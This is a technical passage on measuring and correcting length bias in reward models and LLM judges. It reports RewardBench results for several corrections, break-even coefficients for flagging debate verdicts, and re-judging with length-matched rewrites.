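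They tested the correction on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs with a known better answer. The score averages accuracy over four categories, so unlike a leaderboard correlation, it measures how often individual comparisons are correct. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, across 33 reward models. The length penalty subtracts the same amount per character from every model's scores, and the local average replaces the fitted line with a simple mean.

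| Correction | Average gain | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same length penalty for every model | 2.18 | 5.97 | 1.76 |
| Local average, fitted to each model | 2.29 | 8.34 | 2.73 |
| Local regression, fitted to each model | 2.93 | 9.01 | 1.03 |
| Length penalty followed by local regression | 3.11 | 9.22 | 1.02 |

Local regression lowered the scores of 5 of the 33 models, and adding the penalty first reduced that to 4. Correcting individual comparisons can therefore work well on average, and the losses for these models were small.

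Reward models score on very different scales, so the same penalty is large for one and negligible for another. When the researchers standardised the scores first, the shared penalty gained 2.75 points, close to the 2.93 gained by separate local regressions. They chose the best of ten penalty sizes on the benchmark itself, which somewhat inflates the shared penalty's gain. Even so, most of the advantage of separate corrections seems to have come from putting the models on a common scale.

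RewardBench also favours any correction that penalises length. A rule that always picks the shorter answer is right 60% of the time overall and 90% in the Chat Hard category. Of the correction strengths tested, removing 1.4 times the estimated length effect gave the best average gain (3.14 points), but it also tripled the largest loss to 3.08 points. Overcorrecting shouldn't help if length is unrelated to quality in this benchmark, so some of the average gain arises because shorter answers in RewardBench tend to be better. The same correction could lower accuracy on questions that need long answers.

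The method was less reliable for models trained by direct preference optimisation, whose scores come from how much the training raised an answer's probability. Local regression raised their accuracy by about 1.6 points on average, but one model lost 3.7. The local average lowered Qwen1.5-72B-Chat's accuracy from 71.5% to 49.9%, which is no better than guessing.

A gain in accuracy can hide many wrong reversals because it is a net figure. If a correction reverses 10% of all comparisons and accuracy rises by 3 points, it has fixed 6.5% of all comparisons and made 3.5% wrong. Local regression reversed more comparisons for reward models whose scores were more closely related to length (a correlation of 0.84), as it should. But the published results don't separate the right reversals from the wrong ones.

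Fein and colleagues also object that the curve $\hat g$ comes from answers to many different prompts, whereas a verdict compares two answers to the same prompt. If a reward model gives high scores on prompts that call for long answers, the curve will rise with length even if length doesn't affect its scores within each prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) retested the method on five reward models. The correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037 over all answers but rose slightly among answers to the same prompt. The bias that affects individual verdicts therefore remained, even though the overall correlation had almost disappeared.

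Style control avoids this problem because $z$ always compares two answers to the same question. The version of the calibration method that Huang, Qiu and colleagues apply to GPT-4 as a judge also avoids it. They convert GPT-4's probabilities into log-odds and regress those on the difference in length between the two answers.

### Flagging verdicts that depend on the coefficient

An analyst who knows the margin but not the judge's coefficient can calculate how large the coefficient must be to change the winner. If the judge's log-odds for the longer argument are $L$, the correction produces a tie when the coefficient is $L/z$, the break-even value given in the table.

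| Judge's chance of picking the longer argument | $z = 0.5$ | $z = 1$ | $z = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 1.69 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 2.77 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 4.39 | 2.20 | 1.10 |

A 90% verdict between arguments of similar length would survive a correction for length with almost any judge, but even a slight preference for length could have produced a 55% verdict for a much longer argument. When the shorter argument wins, the break-even coefficient is negative, so length could have led the judge to pick the wrong side only if the judge dislikes length.

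The analyst can then flag every verdict whose break-even coefficient is within the plausible range for the judge. If the analyst knows only that judges average 0.5 with a spread of 0.5, that range is roughly −0.5 to 1.5. In the worked example, the corrected chance for the longer argument then runs from 71% down to 25%. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting 48%, but it doesn't settle which argument should win. The Bayesian regression that Dubois and colleagues describe can replace the flag with a probability, because it gives a distribution for each judge's coefficient. The analyst can recompute the verdict for many values drawn from this distribution and count how often the original winner still wins. If only the average and spread are known, the longer argument would still win in about 42% of draws.

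Evidence about the judge narrows the range quickly. After 400 of its verdicts, partial pooling would put the corrected chance between 57% and 66% if the judge's own estimate of the coefficient were −0.1, and between 34% and 43% if it were 0.9. The winner is clear in both cases. These ranges assume the coefficient is the same for every question. If it also varied between questions with a standard deviation of 0.2, they would widen to 51–71% and 29–49%, which only just exclude 50%.

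A wide range of coefficients flags many verdicts. With coefficients from −0.5 to 1.5 and a style difference of one unit, a win for the longer argument goes unflagged only if the judge's chance of picking it was above 82%. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* found that one openly available judge gave 43% of its pairs probabilities between 20% and 80%, so a large minority of its verdicts could be flagged.

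### Judging again

A flag doesn't show who should have won. The error formula has two factors, and the analyst can reduce one of them, the style difference $z$, without knowing anything about the judge. If both arguments have the same length and formatting, $z$ and the error are both zero, whatever the judge's coefficient. Halving the difference halves the error. This requires rewriting, which may change the content, and then getting a second verdict.

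In the length-matched comparisons by Hu and colleagues, win rates based on GPT-4's judgments were close to those based on people's, which gives some support for equalising length. But mistakes on individual pairs could have cancelled out in these win rates too. Checking single verdicts would require the share of pairs on which GPT-4 and people agreed, before and after matching.

Changing the judge's instructions takes less work than changing the arguments. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), a judge critiques its own first verdict for a named bias and then decides again. This raised the accuracy of one judge, Gemma 4 26B A4B, from 76.4% to 91.6% on a test of verbosity bias, and judges rarely did worse with the procedure than with ordinary prompting. But a judge told to look for verbosity may also mark down length that an argument needs, so the procedure should be tested on pairs in which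 the longer side deserves to win.

General improvements to the prompt are a poor substitute for a length correction. In *Judging the Judges*, the combined prompt significantly improved agreement with human labels for Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama, but not for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also tended to strengthen the preference for padding, so a judge can become more accurate overall and still pick the wrong side when the two differ mainly in length.

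For a single debate, it is probably best to compute the break-even coefficient first, and to get a second verdict only if that coefficient is within the plausible range. The second verdict would be on a version of the debate rewritten so that both sides have equal style. If the two verdicts agree, the winner stands. If they disagree, either length decided the first verdict or the rewriting removed something that mattered, and a person should compare the two versions before anyone relies on the result.
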